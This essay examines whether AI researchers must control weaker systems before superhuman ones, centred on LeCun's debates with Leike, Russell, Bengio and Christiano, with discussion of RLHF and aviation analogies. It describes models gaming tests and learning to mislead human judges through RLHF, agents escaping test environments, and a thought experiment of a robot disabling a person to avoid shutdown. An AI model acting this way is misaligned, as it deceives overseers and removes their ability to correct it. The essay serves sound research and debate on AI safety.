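# Whether controlling systems far more capable than humans requires first controlling less capable ones

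## What is in dispute?

AI researchers disagree about whether people must learn to control less capable systems before they can learn to control ones far more capable than humans. In May 2024, Jan Leike called for urgent work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people when he resigned as head of alignment at OpenAI. Yann LeCun, then a senior researcher at Meta, replied that the field first needed at least "the beginning of a hint" of how to build anything cleverer than a house cat. Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun* reproduces his post.

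The answer affected decisions about money and staff. Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had led a "Superalignment" team at the company since July 2023. In a podcast interview that month, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said OpenAI had committed 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the work. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported that both leaders left within days of each other and, citing Bloomberg, that OpenAI had dissolved the team. If LeCun is right, such a team was years too early. He holds a form of the incremental view, which says people must learn to control superhuman systems by first building and controlling weaker ones. The early-work view says people can do useful work on the problem before they build or master those weaker systems.

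*Control*, in the broad sense, means keeping an AI system's behaviour within what its overseers intend, by any means, such as training, monitoring, restricted access or an off switch. One such means is *alignment*, which is making the system's own goals and dispositions match what its developers or users intend. A misaligned system can still be under control if people watch it closely enough and can stop it. The glossary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction, treating alignment as a propensity of the model and control as an ability to influence it, which includes halting it. As of November 2026, nobody had a dependable way to align AI systems. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) states that the leading companies have yet to find a clear method for training models that reliably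 pursue the goals their developers intend.

### How developers steer a model, and where the method weakens

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied it to GPT-3, which could continue any text but did not reliably do what a user asked. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Next, the language model answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, the reward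 model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores. Developers can repeat the last two stages by ranking the improved model's answers and training a new reward model on them. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the practice stage pushes up the average of

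r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

where *r* is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage began. The second term, with its weight β, penalises the model for drifting away from its earlier habits. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, only a tiny fraction of all possible strings of words mean anything to people, yet the reward model gives every string a score, so that training without the penalty may settle on nonsense that happens to score well.

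The expression has no term for whether the answer is true or safe to act on. Truth affects it only through *r*, which is a guess about what a contractor would like, so its influence depends on the contractors' judgement. In OpenAI's project, contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the researchers generally told them to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge. Skipping is sensible while somebody else has the expertise, but it stops working once the model is better than every available rater.

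*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is dangerous to run, or whether the model is answering questions about it honestly. *Deep Learning for Physicists* points out that a rater in that position can mark down a correct answer because it is hard to follow, or mark up a wrong one because it looks convincing. Training on those ratings holds the model back in the first case and teaches it to look convincing in the second.

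That second mistake allows *reward hacking*, which means earning a high training score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In a well-known early case, a program learning a boat-racing game kept circling to hit the same target because hits earned points. Anyone watching could see that something was wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether ordinary RLHF also produces hacks that human judges miss. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then had people judge the outputs from before and after this training. The readers had three minutes per question. The judges of programs, ten computing and engineering students, had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

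After RLHF, the judges' approval rate rose by 6 to 9 percentage points on the reading task and by 14 on the programming task, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In one version of the reading task, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the judges accepted 65% of the wrong answers after training, up from 41%. The training had unintentionally taught the models habits such as inventing supporting evidence and writing faulty programs that still passed the simple tests people tend to write.

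The experiment used small models, and the judges were weak because of time limits, so it cannot show how a superhuman model would behave. It does establish that the problem can occur without a superhuman model, on a task that the raters cannot check properly. Time limits are not the only cause of poor checking. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2023)* cites a study in which people judging a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors.

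Developers no longer rely on human ratings alone. For mathematics and programming they can reward a model when its answer passes an automatic check, and for other tasks they can have a second model rate the answers. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of such training signals, a model can exploit whatever a test leaves out, and a model that learns from its own ratings can reinforce its own mistakes. As an example of the first problem, Leike writes in a later essay, *Alignment is not solved*, that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet "loves hacking test cases". Somebody still has to judge whether the test is good, and people look at less and less of the work. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that staff at the leading companies review under 0.01% of what AI agents do inside those companies, and that other AI systems monitor most of the rest.

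### Why capability is not a single scale

A *superhuman* system outperforms the best humans in a given domain, and a *generally superhuman* system does so in nearly all domains. Chess programs have been superhuman for decades and are not hard to control. They act only on a board, and the rules determine who wins, so training them doesn't require humans to judge whether a move was good.

Chess is also a favourite example in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote. The paper argues that people mistake their own particular abilities for general ones. Evolution fitted humans to survive in the physical world, so they find walking easy and chess hard, while the reverse is true for computers (Moravec's paradox). Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human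 standards, and writing a program that beats him is not especially difficult. Some animals navigate by echo, which humans do badly. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has objected that a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. The paper replies that no brain has enough of these, and that within its real limits a brain can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

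AI systems' abilities are also uneven, but in different areas. Bengio and colleagues call them "jagged" because in February 2026 the leading systems could write code and answer expert-level science questions, yet struggled to count the objects in a picture or to recover from basic errors in a long task. These examples will soon be out of date, but the unevenness may well persist.

All this makes the house cat an awkward measure of AI capability. In an October 2024 newspaper interview, which Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* summarises, LeCun said that cats have a mental model of the physical world, persistent memory, some reasoning and the ability to plan, and that the most advanced AI models had none of these. A system could fall short of a cat in some of these abilities and still write most of a company's software. Yet in a May 2024 post, LeCun predicted systems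 as smart as cats, some years later systems as smart as humans, and only after that smarter ones, as though intelligence were a single scale. That is hard to reconcile with the later paper. It is fairer to treat the cat as shorthand for a group of abilities that LeCun thinks any really intelligent system must have than as a point on a scale.

If systems can't be ranked on a single scale of capability, "less capable" has to specify at which tasks. RLHF runs into difficulty with programming as soon as a model programs better than its reviewers, regardless of how well it can interpret a cluttered room. To resist human attempts to stop it, a model would need different abilities, such as planning over long periods or noticing when it is being tested. A system may have either set of abilities without the other.

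### Three things "requires first" can mean

People who say that control of weaker systems must come first do not all mean the same thing by it.

Some argue that there is nothing to study until somebody has a design. LeCun said in April 2023, in a post that a commenter quotes under *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, that without a "semi credible design", people worrying about superhuman AI are "discussing the sex of angels", a proverbial phrase for a debate about nothing. He added that, at worst, nobody would find a way to make the systems safe and so nobody would deploy them. Taken strictly, this argument requires only a design, not that anyone has already controlled a system. It also depends on the danger being plain before deployment and on companies then holding back. Another commenter on the same page replied that the real disagreement is about how much warning people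 will get and how reliably a company like Meta would stop.

Holders of the early-work view answer that researchers can study the central difficulty, a weaker overseer in charge of a stronger system, before anyone has designed a superhuman one, by setting up small versions of the problem with existing models. Two lines of research do this. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that help a weaker overseer evaluate a stronger system accurately, for example by having one model criticise another's work. Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a strong model, trained on the flawed labels of a weaker supervisor, performs better than that supervisor. Burns and colleagues studied this by putting a small model in the human's place. They also concede to the no-design reading that nobody yet knows how developers will build superhuman models, and that those models may learn in ways that today's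 do not.

On the repair reading, people learn to make a technology safe only by building it, watching it fail and fixing it. LeCun also took this view in his post, crediting the safety of modern jets to "decades of careful engineering and iterative refinements". Ouyang and colleagues, including Leike, took a milder form of it. They described their approach as iterative and argued that working with existing models shows clearly "what works and what does not". They acknowledged that such work does not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems. Someone can accept this reading and reject the no-design reading, since present models are real enough to practise on. But the repair reading requires failures that people notice and survive. The judges in the experiment by Wen and colleagues approved faulty programs, and a developer who believes that a program works has no reason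 to fix it.

On the tool reading, people use a controlled weaker system to control a stronger one. When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, it set the goal of building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which it would then run on vast amounts of computing power to align superintelligence step by step. In the same announcement, it conceded that RLHF depends on people's ability to supervise and that current techniques "will not scale to superintelligence". OpenAI based its whole plan on the tool reading, but it rejected the no-design reading, since it funded the work years ahead of any such system. Leike described the same plan on the AXRP podcast. Many people who disagree with LeCun's claim about cats agree with him, in this sense, that controlling weaker systems comes first.

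The tool reading also requires the most to be done first. Developers would need a weaker system that they control well enough to trust its research on how to control its successor, and they would need it early enough to use that research. A blueprint or a record of failures and repairs would not be enough.

Others reject both the no-design reading and the tool reading. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, a commentary on the announcement, praises the statement that current methods will not scale but responds to the proposed automated researcher with "Oh no". It objects that a human-level alignment researcher would already be an artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people on almost all cognitive tasks, so developers would have to solve much of the problem before they could use the tool. An engineer might also accept only the repair reading, learning from each generation's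 failures but not relying on one AI system to assess the next.

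## Why might weaker systems have to come first?

LeCun has made the case for the incremental view piece by piece, in posts, talks and interviews. Put together, the pieces form an argument with five premises:

1. The measures that make a system safe depend on its design.
2. Nobody yet knows the design of human-level AI.
3. Capability will rise gradually, so people will build many weaker systems before a superhuman one.
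4. The errors people make with those weaker systems will be small enough to survive and repair.
5. Developers will not deploy a system that they cannot make safe.

If all five claims are true, people should learn control by building and repairing weaker systems, and they lose little by leaving superhuman ones until later. The claims about design explain why early work on controlling superhuman systems would be guesswork. But a problem can be urgent and still be impossible to start on, so the argument relies on gradual progress, small errors and careful developers to show that waiting is safe. Somebody who accepts only the claims about design should be more worried than LeCun is.

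### LeCun's case from 2023 to 2026

LeCun's April 2023 post about the sex of angels replied to Max Tegmark, a physicist whose Future of Life Institute had just called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. LeCun compared worrying about superhuman AI with worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. He accepted that mistakes while refining AI "may hurt some people", as cars and aeroplanes had, but said they would not wipe out humanity. He said that calling the problem unsolvable was "extremely premature, and most likely just false".

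LeCun discussed the proposed pause the same year with Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, and asked how anyone could design seatbelts for a car that doesn't exist. According to *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, he thought developers would try a product on a small scale, look for real rather than imagined harm, and correct or withdraw the product if they found any. He wanted governments to regulate products and leave research alone, and he saw "no intrinsic qualitative difference" between AI and earlier technologies. When OpenAI then gave its Superalignment team four years to solve superintelligence alignment, he answered that nobody "solves" the safety of cars or rockets either.

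Later in 2023, LeCun told TIME magazine why he thought the pessimists were wrong. He attributed to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of human extinction, the idea that a superintelligent system with a slight flaw would take over as soon as somebody switched it on. LeCun compared this to imagining that engineers would build the first transatlantic jet and fill it with passengers without testing it. He agreed that safety was a hard engineering problem, and said people had not begun to solve it "because we don't even have a good design" for such a system.

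In 2023, LeCun wanted a blueprint for a system with some chance of reaching human intelligence before work began on controlling superhuman ones. In his May 2024 reply to Leike, he lowered the bar to a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. By that standard, researchers could start long before anyone had built a human-level system, let alone learned to control it.

LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs to build a different kind of AI. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with a Google executive, he said he had no doubt that machines would one day match people in every domain. But he thought that reaching even animal-like intelligence would take "a few conceptual breakthroughs", and that scaling up existing systems would not be enough.

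LeCun stated the premise that progress is gradual most directly in Seoul in October 2026, while arguing against proposals from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow development. He said that AI evolves gradually across many fields, so an AI with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (Park, 2026). He added that current AI mostly replays knowledge that people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software. This exception is a problem for his view that change won't be sudden, because AI research itself consists largely of mathematics and software. He had recently told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the year's incidents of AI agents breaking out of their test environments were "totally preventable".

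### Safety built into the design

LeCun's proposal for controlling advanced AI, which he calls objective-driven AI, responds to a weakness in language models. As he explained to Manyika, trainers can show a model good answers to common questions, but the number of possible questions is infinite, and the model may produce nonsense when a question is too unlike its training examples. Developers therefore cannot be sure how far the good behaviour they have trained into a model extends.

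An objective-driven system would choose what to do by searching through possible plans. To do so it needs a *world model*, a component that takes the present state of the world and an action the system might take, and predicts the state that would follow:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

The system applies *f* again and again to predict where a whole sequence of actions would lead. It then looks for the sequence that best achieves its task without breaking any rule. One simple way to write this is to have the system choose actions a₀, a₁, … that

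minimise C(s_T), subject to G(sₜ) ≤ 0 at every step t

where *C* measures how far the final state falls short of the task, and *G* is a guardrail, which rises above zero in any forbidden state. Suppose a robot has to fetch coffee, and the guardrail forbids hitting people. If the world model predicts that the fastest route would knock somebody over, the search rejects that route and continues. Nobody has to train the robot on that particular corridor.

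LeCun told TIME that engineers would hard-wire the guardrails so that the system "by construction" could not produce an output that violated them. In Seoul he presented prediction as a requirement for any safety, asking how anyone could make sure that a system would act safely if it could not foresee the consequences of its own actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*).

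The guardrail in this proposal checks predicted states, so its protection is only as good as the world model's predictions, and nobody has yet built a world model that works across everyday life. AMI Labs is trying to build one with joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. This method trains one network to turn an input such as video into an abstract summary, leaving out details that nobody could predict, and trains a second network to predict how the summary will change. A guardrail would have to work on those summaries, so it could not detect a danger if the first network had discarded the detail that makes the situation dangerous. The search may also favour plans whose dangers the world model underestimates, much as RLHF can favour answers whose faults the raters miss. Engineers could measure how serious these problems are only with a working system, which is why the proposal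 fits LeCun's advice to wait. If he is right about the design, people who study the control of language models are working on the wrong kind of system.

Deciding what the guardrails should contain, however, doesn't have to wait for a finished world model. LeCun's 2022 paper on the proposal includes a hard-wired "Intrinsic Cost" module, which supplies the system's basic drives. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that a system built on LeCun's vague suggestions for this module would probably want to escape human control, and would use deceit to do so. He says nobody knows how to write any such cost function that gives strong reason to expect a controllable system while leaving it able to do, for example, human-level scientific research.

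LeCun told TIME that designing guardrails is "somewhat similar to designing laws for people", and he has argued elsewhere that machines are the simpler case because engineers can edit a machine's objectives directly, whereas laws can only reward or punish people from outside. But this doesn't help engineers who don't know what objective to write. The exchange also weakens LeCun's claim that discussion is premature, because Byrnes found a specific problem in a design that existed only on paper, and LeCun could start work on it now.

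### What if a premise is false?

LeCun's critics have attacked each of the five premises, and several of their objections appear in a single Facebook debate from 2019. LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had argued in an essay, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, replied that a machine doesn't need such a drive to be dangerous.

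Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Fetching the coffee is worth 1, and *p* is the chance that the person switches the robot off first. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. Its best policy is therefore to press the button whenever *p* is above zero, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

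LeCun answered that it would take "a fantasy world" for people to be clever enough to build superintelligent machines yet foolish enough to leave out the safeguards. In the example, a designer could add a penalty *c* for pressing the button, and the robot would then leave the person alone whenever *c* was larger than *p*. Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there are too many such caveats to add each one to an objective. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Russell's more general version of this point, that a system optimising something that depends on only some of the variables in the world will often push the others to extreme values, including ones that people care about. Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was answering an earlier post in which LeCun wrote that an AI would have to be "specifically designed to be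 malevolent" to take over the world.

Russell's example bears on the premise that safety depends on design. He argued that people can see that pursuing the wrong objective more effectively is worse without knowing how a future system will achieve its objectives. If that is right, some findings apply to whole families of designs, and researchers can look for them now. Russell concluded that developers should stop giving machines fixed objectives and should make them uncertain about what people want. LeCun, who was already calling the discussion an argument about the sex of angels, replied that no existing AI system was autonomous in the relevant sense, since people trained each one in advance and it then carried out its task without pursuing any objective.

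Russell's calculation applies to a perfect optimiser, and LeCun is right that how closely a real machine resembles one depends on its design. But the machine LeCun proposes searches for the plan with the lowest cost, so it resembles Russell's robot much more than a language model does. Russell's example is therefore more relevant to LeCun's design than to the systems he dismisses.

The premise that nobody knows the design is about the present and will one day be false. Somebody who thinks language models are already an early version of human-level AI can agree with LeCun that safety depends on design and conclude that the work is urgent, because the design can already be studied. LeCun has described his disagreement with Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, in similar terms. He told TIME that Hinton began to worry because Hinton thinks language models are smarter than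 LeCun does and is more optimistic that they could lead to human-level AI.

If progress is not gradual, the last system that people learned to control may be far weaker than the next one they build, and what they learned may not help. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped to develop RLHF, and Yudkowsky have long disagreed about how gradual progress will be. According to *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, Christiano expects fairly smooth progress, in which many companies adopt each small advance and put it to wide use before the next one builds on it. Yudkowsky expects erratic progress with sudden jumps, and a single winner. LeCun has called a very sudden takeoff "utterly impossible". Christiano has some sympathy for this claim but thinks it too strong. He gave a takeoff lasting only months a probability above 10%, and thought that LeCun's talk of adapting along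 the way implicitly ruled out a takeoff that fast as well. The incremental view requires both that progress has no sudden jumps and that it is slow compared with the time people need to notice, understand and repair a fault.

Even if AI progresses slowly, developers may have no convenient time to work on safety. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) agrees with LeCun that human-level AI will not arrive at a single moment, and doubts that one insight will make AI safe. It also expects no clear gap between the first AI that can do expert-level research on its own and the wide deployment of powerful agents. Developers would then have many chances to learn from weaker systems, but no pause to apply the lessons before stronger ones were in use.

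Russell and LeCun both used Facebook as evidence about whether errors stay small. LeCun mentioned that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof that capable people do put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. LeCun called the story unremarkable because bad side effects had emerged and the company had corrected them. He suggested they agreed that nobody can foresee every consequence of an objective, so people must be able to change objectives and must do so when harm appears. The remaining risk was that somebody would accidentally build a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that nobody could change.

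Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, thought this risk would grow with capability. Weak agents' mistakes do limited, local damage. A more capable agent is better at exploiting any gap between what people asked for and what they meant, and does more damage when it succeeds, which may leave people little time or warning. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. If Bengio is right about how damage grows, a record of small, repaired errors is weak evidence that the next error will be small. Some critics go further and argue that repair can fail even when developers are looking for faults.

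LeCun also argued that if people can build an AI clever enough to defeat their attempts to set its objectives, they can build an equally powerful one to set those objectives. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one network, the generator, learns to produce realistic images while another, the discriminator, learns to spot the fakes. Bengio replied that discriminators tend to be biased, and that training a generator against one that has stopped learning doesn't work, because the generator settles on a single kind of output. He thought an AI that set another's objectives would need similar care, and that it wasn't too early to start studying the problem.

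The last premise, that developers will hold back, depends on what they know and how they respond. In a 2023 comment, Christiano traced the dispute to how much warning there will be and how reliable companies are. He distinguished the claim that there is no threat from the claim that people will see the threat and stop, and attributed something closer to the second claim to LeCun. He thought many people would support measuring the danger and creating institutions able to slow down. Of the two questions, he thought the amount of warning was probably more important for technical experts to debate.

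Experiments can also provide evidence about whether weaker systems will give warning of danger. LeCun's approach has a good chance if weak systems show mild forms of the faults that would make strong ones dangerous, because developers who look for these faults will see trouble coming. If the faults appear only in systems that are already hard to stop, the approach fails even if every company means well. The approach also assumes good intentions. Bengio asked how anyone could guarantee that no single person, out of stupidity or greed, would release a dangerous system. Ng's answer to such fears was that governments can order companies to shut down their servers, whereas nobody can recall a virus that has escaped from a laboratory. A shutdown order works only while the system runs on servers that somebody can find and is willing to switch off.

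### The case for leaving the work until later

A separate argument for waiting is that people could do some useful work on superhuman systems today but would do it better later. Ng said in his conversation with LeCun that human-level AI might take another 30 or 50 years, and that until it is closer "it's really difficult to know how that will go." The economist Robin Hanson has similarly argued that, unless AI improves very suddenly, most of this work is better left to people who will know what the systems look like.

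The further off a danger is, the less clearly people can see which work will help. If, for example, one in five of today's research projects will fit the systems that people eventually build, and four in five will fit once the design is clear, then an hour of work done later is worth four done now. The philosopher Toby Ord called this limited foresight "nearsightedness" in a 2014 essay on when to work on risks to humanity's survival.

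Ord also gave reasons for starting early. Some research has to be done in sequence because each result depends on the one before, so hiring many people at the last minute cannot make up for lost years. It also takes time to train researchers and build a field. And early work can set the direction of later work while changing course is still easy. These reasons favour basic questions, methods and researcher training over detailed safeguards for a particular machine, such as LeCun's seatbelts, which should wait.

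The history of RLHF supports starting work on methods early. Christiano and colleagues demonstrated training from human preferences in 2017 on video games and simulated robots. Five years later, Ouyang and colleagues published work applying the method to GPT-3, whose design the earlier researchers did not have. This success shows that researchers can find something useful before the relevant machine exists, though it doesn't show how much other early work came to nothing. Ng opposed the proposed pause but not this kind of work, and he called more research on AI safety, with public funding, a constructive alternative.

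The risk of putting the problem off depends on how soon human-level AI arrives. In 2023 LeCun expected AI to match human intelligence within "the next few decades". In another talk, summarised in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he was optimistic that it could happen in five to ten years, probably with a design other than today's language models. A decade's delay would leave researchers 40 years if Ng's estimate of 50 is right, but no time if human-level AI is five to ten years away. Nobody knows which estimate is right, but early work is most valuable if the shortest one is, because later researchers would then have the least time to make up for its absence.

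## What do the analogies on each side show?

Both sides argue largely by comparison. LeCun and Ng liken superhuman AI to jet engines, cats and crowded planets, and their critics liken it to owls, aliens and dishonest job applicants. A comparison supports an argument only if the two things are alike in the respects that the argument depends on. In this dispute, that comes down to four tests:

1. Can people survive a failure and study it afterwards?
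2. Does the thing behave differently because somebody is testing it?
3. How much time separates the weak version from the strong one?
4. Does the knowledge of how to make it safe depend on its design?

The incremental view is strongest when a technology's failures are survivable, it doesn't react to tests, its strong version arrives long after the weak one, and its safety depends on its design. The less a technology meets these conditions, the stronger the case for starting early.

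### Aircraft

LeCun's two comparisons from aviation are turbojet safety in 1920 and the untested transatlantic jet. In 1920 nobody had patented a turbojet, and the first one flew 19 years later. When TIME printed the transatlantic jet comparison, its editors inserted a note saying that thousands of passengers had died through trial and error in aviation.

Much of the history supports LeCun. The Wright brothers learned to steer gliders before they fitted an engine, and made at least 700 glides in the autumn of 1902 alone. What they learned from controlling the weaker machine carried over to the powered one.

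The Comet, the first jet airliner, is the standard example of a lesson that engineers learned only from crashes. It entered service in May 1952. In January 1954 a Comet broke up in the air near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its fleet, engineers made dozens of changes aimed at every cause they could think of, and flights resumed in March. Two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people. Investigators at Farnborough in England then put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and pumped the cabin pressure up and down to imitate flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, repeated pressurising had fatigued the metal and the cabin split from a crack that had started at the corner of a window.

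The manufacturer, de Havilland, had tested a section of cabin for fatigue by pressurising it repeatedly. It failed after about 18,000 cycles, which seemed a generous margin. But the engineers had earlier pumped the same section up to twice its working pressure to prove its strength. This had stretched the metal around the windows, making the test section more resistant to cracking than the aircraft that carried passengers.

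So a test can mislead even when the object being tested cannot try to pass it. In this case the procedure was at fault, and investigators got the right answer once they tested an ordinary aircraft. An AI system that could recognise a test and behave better during it would be harder to test, because it might also recognise the improved test.

The general principles behind the Comet crashes had been known for decades. In the 1850s and 1860s, the German railway engineer August Wöhler measured how repeated loads break axles. In 1913 the British engineer Charles Inglis calculated how stress gathers at the sharp corners of a hole in a plate. De Havilland's engineers knew of both effects but underestimated the stress beside the Comet's windows. They learned from the crashes that this particular design's safety margin was far too thin.

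Turbojets have a similar history. In 1924 Wilfred Campbell, an engineer at General Electric, published a study of why the discs in steam turbines vibrated until they broke. He didn't have jets in mind, but designers of jet engines still use his diagram to keep the blades away from dangerous speeds. Wind tunnels also predate jets. The Wrights built one in 1901, after their glider produced less lift than they had expected from published figures, and measured about 200 model wings in it. This is good evidence that some safety knowledge outlasts any one design, but weaker evidence for studying machines that don't exist, since Wöhler and Campbell started from axles and discs that had broken.

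People can know a principle in advance and still fail to apply it. In 1959 and 1960, two Lockheed Electras, which were propeller-driven airliners, each lost a wing in flight, and 97 people died. A damaged engine mounting had let the propeller wobble until it shook the wing off. Two American engineers had described this kind of wobble in 1938, but nobody considered it a danger to the Electra until NASA reproduced it in a wind tunnel after the crashes.

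A redesigned Comet carried the first paying jet passengers across the Atlantic in October 1958, so LeCun is right that nobody simply built a transatlantic jet and hoped it would work. But the redesign took more than four years, and Boeing's rival jet, which entered service the same month, took most of the market. A company that stops to repair an AI system might be unable or unwilling to wait that long.

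The Comet's failures also killed only the people on board. LeCun's argument depends on AI failures being limited in the same way. Aviation's record shows how well people learn from failures that are small compared with the society studying them, but it can't show that AI failures will be that small.

### Mars, the asteroid and the cat

The comparison with Mars comes from Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, a 2015 interview with Ng, who was then at the Chinese search company Baidu. Ng said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said both might become serious problems in hundreds of years, and he knew of no productive way to work on either now. According to Future of Life Institute's *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015), he soon changed the example to overpopulation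 on Alpha Centauri.

The comparison depends on the problem being centuries away, but by 2023 Ng was speaking of 30 or 50 years. His evidence in 2015 came from machine translation. Computers had been trained on far more parallel English and Chinese text than any person could read, yet they translated much worse than people, so he concluded that human-level AI needed "significantly different algorithms". Two years later Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and tried it first on translation. Ng was right that translation needed a new design, but an analogy set centuries away could not help predict how soon one would be found.

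Besides being distant, overpopulation is an unusually manageable problem. It builds up over generations, anybody can count the settlers, and the settlers don't try to avoid being counted. If losing control of AI would be similar, waiting is reasonable even if the problem arrives early.

Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), answers Ng with two comparisons. He argues that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take. He also says a better comparison with Mars would be a plan to move the human race there without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat. Ng's settlers face a slow problem that they can correct as they go, whereas Russell's need air on the day they land. The two men disagree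 about which kind of problem controlling AI is, and neither Mars analogy provides evidence on that.

The asteroid analogy correctly shows that when to start depends on how long the work takes as well as on when the danger comes. But it makes early work look more promising than it is for AI. The same mechanics governs every asteroid, so people can practise on a harmless one, as NASA did in 2022 when it crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and measurably changed its orbit. Nobody has an equally general theory of AI systems. An asteroid also doesn't start small and grow, so the analogy leaves out the stage of weaker systems that the incremental view relies on.

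LeCun's house cat is more of a milestone than an analogy, since he asks only for a hint of a design for something cleverer than a cat. A cat's failures are trivial and easy to study. People manage cats with closed doors, food and visits to the vet, and these methods work because a cat is less capable than its keeper and can't pick a lock or persuade its owner to let it out. If more capable systems kept the design of an artificial cat, building one might still teach engineers a great deal about that design, such as whether a guardrail works on a world model's predictions. Real cats provide no evidence for or against LeCun's forecast that years will separate cat-level machines from human-level ones.

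### Owls, aliens and job applicants

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the control problem to a wide audience, opens with "The unfinished fable of the sparrows". A flock of sparrows decides that an owl would be a great help with building nests and watching for the cat. Pastus, an elder, sends the flock to look for an owlet or an egg. One sparrow, Scronkfinkle, asks whether they should first learn how to tame owls. Pastus replies that finding an egg will be hard enough, so they should start there. The flock flies off, and the two or three sparrows who stay behind try to work out how to tame an owl. They soon find that taming is difficult, as Pastus had said, "especially in the absence of an actual owl to practice on". They carry on, afraid that the others will return with an egg before they have an answer.

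People usually cite the fable against the incremental view, but its ending supports much of LeCun's argument. Early work on control is very hard without an owl to study, and Bostrom doesn't say that it succeeds. The fable does suggest that if taming is that hard, the flock should not fetch the egg before learning to tame an owl.

Whether this carries over to AI depends largely on how well the owl represents it. An owlet grows up within months, a grown owl eats sparrows, and a flock that loses control of it gets no second attempt. Its instincts are also fixed, so the sparrows can only try to manage what hatches. AI developers have some influence over the dispositions of the systems they build, though their methods are imperfect, and they build many weaker systems along the way. Pastus mentions that a crow chick or a baby weasel might serve as a helper instead of an owl, but nobody in the flock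 thinks of practising on one, as the incremental view would advise. Those who think today's language models are early forms of far more capable systems can say that developers now have something to practise on. LeCun would answer that such systems will not develop from language models.

Russell's analogy of a message from aliens has no stage corresponding to weaker AI systems. *Stephen Hawking*, a 2014 newspaper article that Hawking wrote with two other physicists and Russell, asks what people would do if a superior civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades. They would hardly reply, "OK, call us when you get here". In Russell's 2019 book, the aliens give 30 to 50 years' warning and receive an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office. Henshall's *Stuart Russell* reports Russell's later remark that humanity "returned to the office" at the end of March 2023,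 when thousands of people signed the open letter calling for a pause.

The message is a fair criticism of indifference, but it gives no reason to think that preparation would work. Humanity would know almost nothing about the visitors, could not practise on weaker ones and could not examine any before they landed. LeCun's objection that there is nothing to study would be strongest in that situation. The case for early work is better for AI, because people build the systems one after another and can test each of them. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, quotes a remark by Hinton that reflects this difference, since people who create something have some say in what it is like and when it arrives.

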